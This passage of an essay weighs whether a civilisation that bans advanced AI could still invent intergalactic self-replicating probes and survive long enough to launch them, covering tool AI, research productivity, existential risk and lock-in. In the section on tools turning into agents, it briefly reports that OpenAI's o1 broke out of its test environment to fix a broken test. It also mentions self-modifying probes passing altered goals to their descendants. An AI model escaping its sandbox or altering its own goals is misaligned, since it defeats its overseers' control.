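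A probe design also doesn't have to succeed every time. If each successful probe launches k copies and each copy has a chance p of succeeding, the number of probes tends to grow as long as k × p is greater than 1. If k is 100 and p is only 5%, each success leads to five more on average, and the chance that its descendants die out is below 1%. If 40 such probes reached a new galaxy, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded.

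The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. If none of the probes can cope with some common problem, they will all fail. Sending several different designs would help, as would giving probes a wide choice of targets. High failure rates would also be acceptable only for machines. A programme might still settle a galaxy after losing 95% of its probes, but it would be monstrous to accept that rate among children it tried to raise.

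### Copying errors

A line of probes that crosses the Milky Way in steps of ten light-years makes about 10,000 copies in succession. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful error that its descendants inherited, about 37% of such lines would reach the far side without such an error. If the chance were one in a million, 99% would.

Errors in a probe's instructions are easier to prevent than errors in its hardware. A fixed program can store several copies of the instructions, compare them, and block the launch of any descendant whose instructions don't match. Hardware errors can build up even when the digital blueprint remains perfect, because a worn machine tool makes slightly worse tools, which make worse ones again. To prevent this, probes would have to measure their work against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. This requires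 good adaptive control but not general intelligence.

Fewer generations of copying also mean fewer chances for error. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, launchers near the Sun send a probe directly to each galaxy, so the first probe to reach each one is built in the solar system.

More intelligence could make some errors worse. Hein and Baxter suggest that a Philosopher might be a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself, including its goals, once it can prove the change will bring higher rewards. They note that nobody knows how to ensure such a system avoids harmful actions. A probe with a fixed design might get stuck on an unusual asteroid, whereas one that can redesign itself might solve the problem but pass on altered goals to all its descendants. If the altered probe also copied itself faster, its descendants would eventually outnumber those of other probes.

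### Sending help by radio

People at home could do some of the open-ended design after launch. Engineers already update the software on distant spacecraft, and Hein and Baxter imagine sending whole AI systems between stars as signals. A probe could also send home a detailed model of its surroundings, which researchers could experiment with to find a solution.

Within the Milky Way, a probe could need much less intelligence if it could request help and wait for a reply. A probe on the far side of the galaxy would wait roughly 150,000 years for an answer from Earth, a trivial delay on a cosmic scale. Settlers at a nearer star might answer much sooner. The probe would only need to recognise that it was stuck, describe the problem and stay in working order until the reply came, though lasting that long might be difficult.

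Two-way communication is impractical over intergalactic distances. A probe in Andromeda would wait about five million years for a reply from Earth, and a message sent home from the edge of the reachable universe would never arrive. But Earth could still send updates ahead to the probe's destination. A probe at 99% of light speed takes about ten million years longer than light to cover a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, which would add to the gap. Researchers could therefore keep improving the instructions for about ten million years after launch, and the final version would still arrive before the probe. If the probe travelled at 80% of light speed, they would have 250 million years.

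Instructions sent to the probe would arrive as an extremely faint signal, so it would first have to build a large receiver. It would also need a way to reject forged instructions. Even so, the software on board would have to handle only the early stages without help, and ordinary human researchers could spend longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed improving the software for the later stages.

### Machines in 2025 and 2026

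Following Moravec, Metzger and colleagues expected robots to reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030 and a human by 2050. Abilities have not developed in that order. By 2026, general-purpose AI models could write software and reason about abstract problems, which Moravec placed at the top of his scale, but robots still could not match an animal's skill in moving about and handling unfamiliar things.

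Spacecraft operators remain cautious about autonomy. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance Mars rover made its first drives planned by a generative AI model instead of people, but engineers on Earth checked the commands before sending them. Missions such as Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx have collected samples from asteroids, but none has refined the material and made a working machine from it.

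In 2020, before most of this progress in software, Borgue and Hein named immature AI as the main obstacle to full self-replication. Their concerns about mining, chip-making and compact factories are much less outdated. If a ban froze general AI at its present level, people would have better planning and design software than any of these authors had, but would still have to solve most of the industrial problem.

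### What each ban would forbid

| Design | Superintelligence-only ban | General-agent ban | Digital-minds ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's remotely controlled factory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Borgue and Hein's partial replicator | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Metzger and colleagues' industry at mouse level | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless such robots count as minds |
| The same industry with human-level robots | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
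| Freitas's probe with "basic AI" | Allowed | Allowed if the AI is narrow | Allowed if the AI is narrow |
| Tipler's ship with uploaded humans | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Explorer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Philosopher | Allowed up to about human level | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Founder | Allowed up to about human level | Probably forbidden if it builds habitats or raises children | Probably forbidden if it builds habitats or raises children |
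| Ambassador | Allowed up to about human level | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The superintelligence-only ban would allow some form of every type of probe, but it would presumably forbid a Philosopher that could improve itself without limit. Hein and Baxter mention a proof by the logician John Myhill that a machine can build a successor able to prove more than it can, and that the successor can do the same in turn. Such a probe might be legal at launch but have superintelligent descendants several generations later, when they would be too far away to inspect.

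Superintelligence might help an Ambassador if it met a more advanced alien AI. Hein and Baxter use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to argue that a weaker program cannot in general prove that a stronger one is safe. But a superintelligent probe would face the same limit if the alien AI were more capable still, and a probe settling an empty galaxy would not need diplomacy.

The ban on general agents is the hardest to apply. It allows a narrow probe that copies a fixed design, but even that probe needs many narrow programs. Regulators would have to decide whether those programs together had become a general agent once they were on a spacecraft that nobody could supervise.

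## Could human researchers with tool AI invent the technology?

A probe that copies a fixed design could work with modest intelligence, but somebody has to design it, along with the Dyson swarm, the launcher and the engines. Some longtermists expect technology to stagnate permanently without advanced AI, because the scientific problems are so far beyond our present abilities. But Armstrong and Sandberg think self-replicating machines and AI could plausibly arrive within a few millennia.

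Neither side offers a detailed forecast. Those who predict stagnation say some projects might take unaided researchers thousands of years, but that is very little time on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg admit it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to estimate "when, how and if" anyone could build it. They also expect advances in AI to help people automate more tasks, so their figure of a few millennia may be too short for a world that has banned many of those advances.

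### Growing to the Sun's output

Energy gives a rough idea of the time involved. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to match the Sun is

t = ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The last column uses Ord's estimate of one part in 5 billion a year.

| Growth per year | Time to match the Sun's output | Reachable galaxies lost meanwhile |
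|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,100 years | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 31,000 years | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.01% | 306,000 years | 1 in 16,000 |

With 1% annual growth in energy use, a civilization would be using a millionth of the Sun's output after about 1,700 years. That would be enough to collect the energy for the fusion-braked probes in another 700 years.

Most of this growth would have to happen in space, because after about 900 years at 1% a year, people would be using as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The larger problem is that the calculation assumes steady exponential growth, and economists have found reasons to doubt that it can continue.

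### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises the economy's productivity by a fixed percentage. For the United States, it measures research output by the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It measures research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity, the ratio of growth to effort, has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort roughly every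 14 years just to keep growth steady.

This average could be misleading if researchers kept opening new fields where progress was easy at first, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual fields. Chip makers doubled transistor density about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled, though they consider those data less reliable.

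Research effort cannot outgrow the population forever. The blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s came from temporary changes. If that is right, even 1% growth for 3,000 years looks optimistic.

However, *Draft for comment*, an essay for advocates of technological progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Settling other galaxies requires a long but finite list of inventions, which don't have to sustain exponential economic growth. Research productivity in semiconductors may also have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research quickly and used up the easier ideas. A civilization that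 worked more slowly would take longer to exhaust them.

### What if the population shrinks?

A falling population is a more serious threat. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that fertility in rich countries is already too low to keep their populations stable, which takes slightly more than two children per woman. In the 2019 United Nations data he used, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

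In his simplest model, everyone works and occasionally has a new idea, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a fraction η every year, the growth rate shrinks with it, and income per person approaches a ceiling:

final income = present income × exp(g ÷ η)

Here g is the present growth rate of income. If g and η are both 1%, people end up 2.7 times as rich as today. If ideas also get harder to find at the rates Bloom and his co-authors estimated, income levels off only 60–90% above today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1% a year would fall below a million after about 900 years.

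In this scenario, all the research the population would ever do adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level, because soon hardly anyone is left to do it. Humanity might therefore never invent the probe, even with a billion years available.

Encouraging births might also become harder to justify over time. Society benefits from an additional child partly through the ideas the child will have as an adult, and that benefit is smaller when knowledge is already plentiful and new ideas are rare. In one version of the model, if a society waits too long, its planet ends up empty even if it then adopts the best policy for its members' welfare. But that policy is chosen without regard to other galaxies, and a society that cared about them would have another reason to encourage births.

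Jones says that his results are not a forecast. He suggests that AI could supply ideas in place of people, that medicine could reduce mortality to zero, or that groups with high fertility could eventually predominate. The ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades, may be one such group. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that grew by 2% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, the group would make up half the population after about 230 years. This would happen only if the group's children kept their parents' habits, which many might not. But over thousands of years there would be many such groups, and it would take only one that lasted to reverse the decline.

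### How much could time and more researchers do?

If the population stays constant, living standards in the same model rise without limit, but ever more slowly. The equations show how slowly. Assume that productivity now grows by 1% a year, that ideas get harder to find at the faster of the rates Jones considers, and that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. After t years with k times today's research effort, productivity has multiplied by

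the cube root of (1 + 0.03 × k × t)

For comparison, income per person in the United States has grown roughly twentyfold in the past 150 years, while transport advanced from steam locomotives to spacecraft. The table shows how long another gain of that size would take, and how long two in a row would take.

| Research effort compared with today | Twentyfold gain | Two such gains, or 400-fold |
|---|---|---|
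| The same | 270,000 years | 2.1 billion years |
| 10 times | 27,000 years | 210 million years |
| 1,000 times | 270 years | 2.1 million years |

Nobody knows how large a productivity gain a self-replicating probe would require, and productivity only loosely measures what engineers can build. If one twentyfold gain is enough, today's number of researchers could achieve it by the time about 0.005% of the reachable galaxies had moved out of reach. If it takes two successive twentyfold gains, about a third of those galaxies would be out of reach before they finished, and the Earth would have become uninhabitable long before that. Having a long time available therefore answers the worry about stagnation only if the remaining inventions are not too hard or research effort can grow far beyond its present level.

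Waiting longer could be useless if people lose knowledge along the way. Jones notes that some civilizations forgot fundamental ideas as they declined. If people lost 0.01% of their knowledge each year, a constant research effort at today's level could never raise productivity above about 4.6 times its present value. To reach the twentyfold gain, they could lose no more than about a millionth of their knowledge each year. Digital archives might preserve documents that well, but engineers also rely on skills they learn by working together, and those skills disappear when an industry closes.

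More people would help with both problems. Space habitats around the Sun might support a thousand times today's population, which the Earth could not. Crews could also settle the Milky Way before anyone invented a probe that could reach distant galaxies, and their descendants around millions of stars could continue the research. News of a discovery might take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, but that is short compared with the delays in the table.

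Another option is to increase what each person can contribute. The cheapest way is to find talent that societies now waste. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions researchers the world has missed out on because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors.

Cognitive enhancement could go further, perhaps through embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or brain implants. In the model, making a population ten times as inventive speeds up progress as much as making it ten times as large. Enhanced people could also choose their own problems and run their own projects, which machines would not be allowed to do under a strict ban. That may be why Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in genetically engineered geniuses.

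None of the AI treaties discussed so far aims to forbid enhancement, but the same public might want to forbid it. Aguirre cites existing government limits on eugenics and human bioengineering as precedents for limiting AI. Nobody knows how far enhancement could raise inventiveness, either. Embryo selection can only choose among variants the parents already have, and each new generation takes decades to grow up. On a cosmic scale, a low limit on what enhancement can achieve would matter much more than a delay of decades.

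### What could tool AI add?

A tool that makes every researcher ten times as productive would also move humanity down a row in the table. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could do much more than that without any general agent in charge. His proposal, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including developing new systems. Some of these new systems may be agents, but progress does not depend on agents.

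His account of engineering design shows how this might work:

1. One program discusses the project with people and turns their words and sketches into a rough description.
2. Another turns the description into technical specifications, with objectives and constraints.
3. The core of the system proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, then repeats the process.
4. A shared library stores useful designs so that later projects can build on them.
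5. The designs that pass screening go into use, and experience with them improves the next round.

People would choose among the options and could change the objectives. Each component has a limited job, and none has to pursue a goal in the outside world. Drexler expects the real tools to be more specialised than this outline suggests, because designing a chip has little in common with designing an aircraft's structure. A probe project would need both kinds of tool and many more, but human engineers already divide their work in much the same way.

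A permanent ban on superintelligence would probably not allow the full version of Drexler's proposal. He describes services at a superintelligent level that together cover nearly every task, which would count as superintelligence under any definition based on performance. He also says that the services could build a superintelligent agent unless constrained. Regulators would therefore have to stop development well before the services became comprehensive. Since 2019, developers have also moved away from separate systems and now usually train one general model and adapt it to many tasks, which makes it harder to permit the useful services while forbidding the dangerous ones.

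Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose "Scientist AI", a single general system that does not act. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would keep no memory between questions, and its training would never reward it for changing anything in the outside world.

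In research, the system would use the existing data to estimate how probable each competing theory is, then suggest the experiments expected to reduce the uncertainty most. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. For example, if several theories explained why a refinery failed on asteroid rock, the system could propose the test most likely to distinguish between them.

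A Scientist AI would be general and perhaps highly intelligent, but it would have little autonomy, so a general-agent ban could allow it. Limits on computation might not allow it, because Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, which the draft treaties cap. The Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody has shown that a system built this way would match the best existing models. The designers acknowledge that asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents. They also hope to use it to build superintelligence more safely, which a permanent ban would rule out.

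### Would agents be much better?

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. First, human decisions limit speed. If they take up a tenth of a research project's time, tools can make the project at most ten times faster, even if they do everything else instantly. Second, human involvement can make results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games.

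The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to run next, and the same skills improve its answers. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern concludes that a world with only tools is unstable, because anyone who uses agents will outcompete those who don't.

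Gwern's argument from competition is strong evidence that a ban would be hard to keep, but weaker evidence about what people could achieve if they kept it. A company that is ten times slower than its rivals will probably fail, but a civilization without rivals nearby can take ten times as long to design a probe. The comparison between the best agent and the best tool also doesn't show that the tool is inadequate. Many of the actions on his list take place inside a program, such as deciding which part of an image to examine closely, and a ban on general agents would not need to forbid these. Some AI researchers add that models learn most of what they know from predicting fixed data, and much less from acting.

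A bigger problem is that capable tools may turn into agents by themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not the engineers want this. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that was not working. The Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid this by training AI differently. If it failed, a strict ban might leave only weak or very specialised tools, and progress would have to come from more researchers, human enhancement and more time.

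### AI in science by 2026

Some of AI's contributions to science came from systems that all three bans would allow. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as progress that did not require an agent. A similar narrow tool could search for alloys that withstand radiation, or for reactions that extract metal from a particular type of rock.

By 2026, however, developers were putting much of their effort into general models that work as agents in software, mathematics and other research. Such a model writes a program, runs it, reads the result and selects what to try next. The superintelligence-only ban would allow this up to about human level, but the general-agent ban would forbid it. Researchers under the general-agent ban could still ask the same model single questions and carry out each step themselves, but the work would be slower.

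Restricting researchers to tool AI would probably hinder mathematics least. Proving a given statement is a bounded task, and a simple program can check a formal proof regardless of who or what found it. A self-replicating factory is harder to check. Simulations can rule out bad designs, but engineers would still have to run the machines for years on real rock, find out why they broke and build new ones. Agents could plan these trials faster than people, but they could not make a machine wear out sooner under normal use.

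## Can a civilisation without superintelligence last long enough?

Without superintelligence, inventing a probe that can reach other galaxies might take from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands of years. That delay would put few galaxies out of reach, but people would have to survive it, and even a small risk of catastrophe each century adds up over that time.

### How dangerous is one century?

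The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The precipice*, which puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Most of the breakdown below appears in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post by MichaelA. The figures for pandemics are also in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

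| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |

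Excluding AI, Ord's risk estimates combine to about 9%. Well over half of that comes from unforeseen dangers and a mixed category that includes permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, aliens and microbes brought back from other planets, and these estimates have the least evidence behind them. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks even that range is too narrow.

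Other estimates differ widely. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites a 2008 conference at Oxford whose participants gave a median estimate of a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median was 6% among experts and 1% among forecasters with strong track records. All of these figures include the risk from AI. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilization will collapse this century, but a longtermist would consider a collapse a very small loss if people recovered within a few thousand years.

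In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk from nuclear war had risen, though both are small parts of his total risk estimate. In June 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the possibility that the highest risk estimates are 50,000 times too high. People who look for the biggest risks tend to pick out the ones they have overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the estimates were that far off, natural disasters would be the main danger.

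A ban on superintelligence would not reduce the AI entry to zero. MichaelA notes that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might include people misusing AI or AI systems destabilizing nuclear strategy, and both could happen without superintelligence. Bostrom also expects non-AI risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear. The 9% could therefore be too low for a world with a ban, even if Ord is right about the present.

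### From one century to ten thousand years

If the risk in every century is r, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 39% | 0.008% | About zero | About zero |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | About zero | About zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | About zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
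| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At 1% annual growth, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 3,100 years. To have an even chance of surviving that long, people would need to keep the average risk below 2.2% a century. The limit would be 0.26% if the inventions took 27,000 years and 0.026% if they took 270,000. To meet these limits, Ord's 9% would have to fall by a factor of about 4, 35 or 350.

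These calculations treat the risk as known, which makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 5% a century and a 10% chance that it is only 0.01%. The average is about 4.5%, and a constant risk of 4.5% would leave a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 years. But the overall chance of surviving that long is about 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is very low. Someone who doubts that humanity can become safe, but isn't sure, should therefore think long-term survival much more likely than a single best guess about risk would suggest.

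### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it now has much less value than longtermists usually claim. In his simplest model, each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r, so the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If existential risk stays constant at 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as the present century, compared with almost a thousand times as much at 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century. This is true however high the risk is, because the people who survive will face the same danger again in the next century.

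Rapid expansion through space adds much to the expected value of the future only if people are likely to survive long enough to use the cosmic endowment. If they spread outward in every direction at a fixed speed, the value of each century might grow with the cube of the time elapsed. Cutting this century's risk to human survival by a tenth would then be worth 75 billion times the value of the present century if the risk were 0.02% a century, but only about 60 times if it were 20%.

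Longtermists usually reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", which the research organisation Rethink Priorities describes as the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if people get through the present period. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the longtermist's conclusion if the dangerous period is short. With a risk of 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of one century, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive until the safe period.

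A ban on superintelligence could prolong the dangerous period, since superintelligence might end it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found the arguments for a coming drop in risk too weak if they did not appeal to AI. The later paper sets AI aside as too complicated to treat briefly. His objections therefore apply most directly to a world that has banned superintelligence.

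### Could people lower the risk themselves?

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord imagines humanity as a whole acquiring virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people stay much the same. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk enough. For example, unity would help because a country that protects only its own citizens ignores most of the people a catastrophe would kill. But India and China each have over 15% of the world's population, so taking everyone's lives into account would raise the stakes for either country less than sevenfold.

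Surviving until launch requires less safety than lasting through the very long future Thorstad has in mind. If the inventions take only a few thousand years, a fourfold reduction in risk would give people an even chance of surviving until then.

A permanent ban would also suggest that governments were cooperating unusually well. If they could track computer chips and stop anyone who cheated, they could probably control DNA synthesis machines in a similar way, which would address one of the largest risks on Ord's list. But an authority with those powers could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe, and enforcing the ban with military strikes could start a war.

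Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic argument for why the risk should fall. In his model, people divide their labour between making consumer goods and making the world safer. The risk at a given time depends on consumption C and safety output H:

risk = δ × C^ε ÷ H^β

As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose from an early death. They should then move enough labour into safety for the risk to fall towards zero. Growth makes everyone less safe at first but safer later, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period.

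Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but has two main doubts. The first is that the largest risks come from new technology, not from consumption as the model assumes. Safety research can create dangers too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also aim one at it. His second doubt is that the model assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

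The argument relies on people becoming much richer, which might not happen under a ban. If growth levels off because the population shrinks or ideas run out, people might remain permanently at the stage where they can build terrible weapons but won't pay for adequate protection. Slower research would also delay new weapons, so stagnation could help if most of the danger comes from inventions nobody has made yet, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from weapons that already exist.

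### Comparing superintelligence on the same scale

Superintelligence might reduce nearly all of these risks. Bostrom suggests that an aligned system could help prevent wars, counter new bioweapons and predict the effects of major decisions. But building it would concentrate a large risk in a short period. The table shows how low the risk per century would have to be under a ban for survival until launch to be equally likely on both paths. These figures hold if a superintelligence that doesn't cause a catastrophe ends all other risks and launches the probes soon afterwards.

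| Chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe | Ban lasting 3,100 years until launch | 10,000 years | 270,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34% a century | 0.11% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 0.69% | 0.026% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 2.3% | 0.085% |

On Ord's figures, superintelligence does better in every column because the risk of 9% a century is above every threshold. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 99% chance of killing everyone would tolerate a risk of up to 14% a century over 3,100 years, so they would prefer the ban if invention was quick. The assumptions favour superintelligence, which might in fact leave some risks in place or allow a few people to seize power permanently.

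The ban could also fail while people are still waiting. If it had a 5% chance of breaking down each century, it would have a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000. If the ban failed, people would face the danger from superintelligence anyway, perhaps during a war or a political collapse.

A pause can end before anyone invents the probe. Bostrom reports that, in a model by Damon Binder, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. A background risk of 9% a century is about 0.09% a year, so another year of delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than that proportion, for example from 50% to at least 50.05%. Even slow safety research could justify a long wait, but if it stopped making progress, further delay would only add risk.

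### What changes after settlement

Once settlements can found new settlements, the survival table no longer applies. Suppose each settlement has a 5% chance of failing per century and founds a successful new one every 500 years on average. A civilization confined to Earth with that risk would almost certainly be gone within 10,000 years. But settlements would be founded four times as fast as they fail, so a civilization that starts with one settlement has a 75% chance of never dying out, and one that starts with five has a 99.9% chance. Civilization could therefore last even if no single government or culture did.

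This works only if the settlements fail independently. If all the settlements also share a 0.5% risk of destruction each century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is at most 61%, however many settlements there are. Ord says that the risks from disease, war and tyranny can be partly shared between planets. A misaligned AI might affect nearly all the settlements, and so might vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

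Settlements within the solar system would give little protection against the largest risks. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. He accepts that people would be safer if they lived around many stars, but expects spreading that far to take many millennia. That would be too late to help with the dangers a longtermist considers urgent, but it may be soon enough to secure the rest of the future.

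Distance is much better protection between stars. An infected crew on a 400-year voyage would probably die or recover long before arriving. Instructions for making a pathogen could be sent by radio, but somebody at the other end would have to follow them. Some settlements might also cut off contact for religious reasons or out of fear, and a few such groups would be enough for humanity to survive.

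### Could spreading out create new dangers?

Some critics think space settlement would make an existential catastrophe more likely. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion within the solar system would bring powerful new weapons and many rival societies with no common government. Lasers might strike across the inner solar system as quickly as missiles now cross a continent. He concedes that such rapid attacks would be impossible over the distances of the outer solar system and beyond.

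His argument applies especially well to the machines that Armstrong and Sandberg propose. A 15-tonne craft travelling at 80% of light speed would hit a planet with the energy of about 200 billion tonnes of TNT, dozens of times the combined yield of today's nuclear weapons, and the launchers could fire huge numbers of them. The period in which people build a Dyson swarm but have not yet settled other stars could therefore be one of the most dangerous in history. It might last only a few decades or centuries, but a civilization would have to survive it with the institutions it had at the time.

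The philosopher Émile Torres expects the danger to continue between stars, because settlements would grow apart biologically and culturally, and no government could keep the peace over such distances. Each settlement might decide to attack before the others did. A projectile launched from the nearest star at 99% of light speed would arrive only about two weeks after the light from its launch, so its target would have very little warning.

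However, the attacker would have to destroy every habitat around the target star, including small ones that could change course, and would risk retaliation decades later. The settlements would also have much less to fight over, since they could trade little except information. Torres's argument is a good reason to expect some wars, but wars would end the whole civilization only if they spread faster than new settlements.

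*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists disasters that could spread through an entire galaxy, including hostile self-replicating machines, vacuum collapse and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. JordanStone thinks that with enough independent groups, someone would almost inevitably cause such a disaster unless a very effective government prevented it. If people lived around 100 billion stars, and those at each star had a one in a trillion chance per century of starting one, the galaxy would face a risk of about 10% per century.

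That calculation depends entirely on whether such a disaster is possible. If physics does not allow anyone to trigger vacuum collapse, more settlements do not make it more likely. One reply to JordanStone's post argues that most of the proposed disasters either rest on doubtful physics or, like hostile machines, are things people could defend against. If vacuum collapse is possible, an alien civilization could also cause it, so humanity would not avoid the danger by staying at home.

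Another reply to the same post suggests that probes travelling in opposite directions near the speed of light would escape a shared disaster. Speed alone would not protect them, because light eventually overtakes any slower craft in space that isn't expanding. But expansion does permanently separate distant galaxies. Two galaxies 10 billion light-years from Earth in opposite directions are 20 billion light-years apart, and nothing leaving one today could ever reach the other. No single disaster could destroy settlements in both, though enough separate ones could still destroy most of what people had built.

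A civilization led by superintelligence would face many of the same dangers, so they do not all count against the ban. But it might be better at preventing them, because superintelligent systems could enforce a common set of rules around every star, whereas human settlers would have to rely on governments that change over time.

### How AGI could hold an institution together

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence could keep an institution faithful to its original aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. An earlier Cold Takes blog post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, called its own case for this kind of stability "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing detail.

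Human institutions change partly because their members die. Their successors have their own interests and must interpret old rules in situations the founders never imagined. The meaning of a constitution can change completely even if its text stays the same. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and outsiders can conquer the state or persuade its leaders to abandon its aims.

With AGI, the founders could store a detailed description of their values in many places and correct copying errors digitally. They could also keep a mind that understood those values, either an AI or an emulated human brain. The institution could then ask a fresh copy of that mind to judge each new question. Other copies could check the institution's AI staff for changes in their goals and restore earlier versions if they found any. If only AIs checked in this way ran the economy and the armed forces, the institution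 would not depend on each generation of people agreeing with it.

The argument assumes that people can build AGI that reliably shares the founders' aims, and that the institution is strong enough to defeat external enemies, for example because the leading powers agreed to create it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented.

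This kind of stability requires general agents but not superintelligence. A ban on general agents would therefore forbid the most promising way to make the ban permanent. A ban on superintelligence alone would allow it, as long as the guardians stayed at about human level and did not together amount to a superintelligence. Without AGI, a ban would have to survive through treaties, education and habit. These might last for centuries, but few human institutions have lasted even two thousand years, and all of those have changed a great deal.

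### Enforcing a ban between stars

Settling other stars makes a permanent ban much harder to enforce. Even at the nearest star, inspectors on Earth would learn of a violation more than four years after it happened. A training run at the draft treaty's upper limit takes about two years on sixteen H100s, so the settlers could finish one before anyone on Earth knew they had started. A ship sent in response at 10% of light speed would take another 42 years to arrive. If the settlers were 100 light-years away, it would arrive more than a thousand years after the violation.

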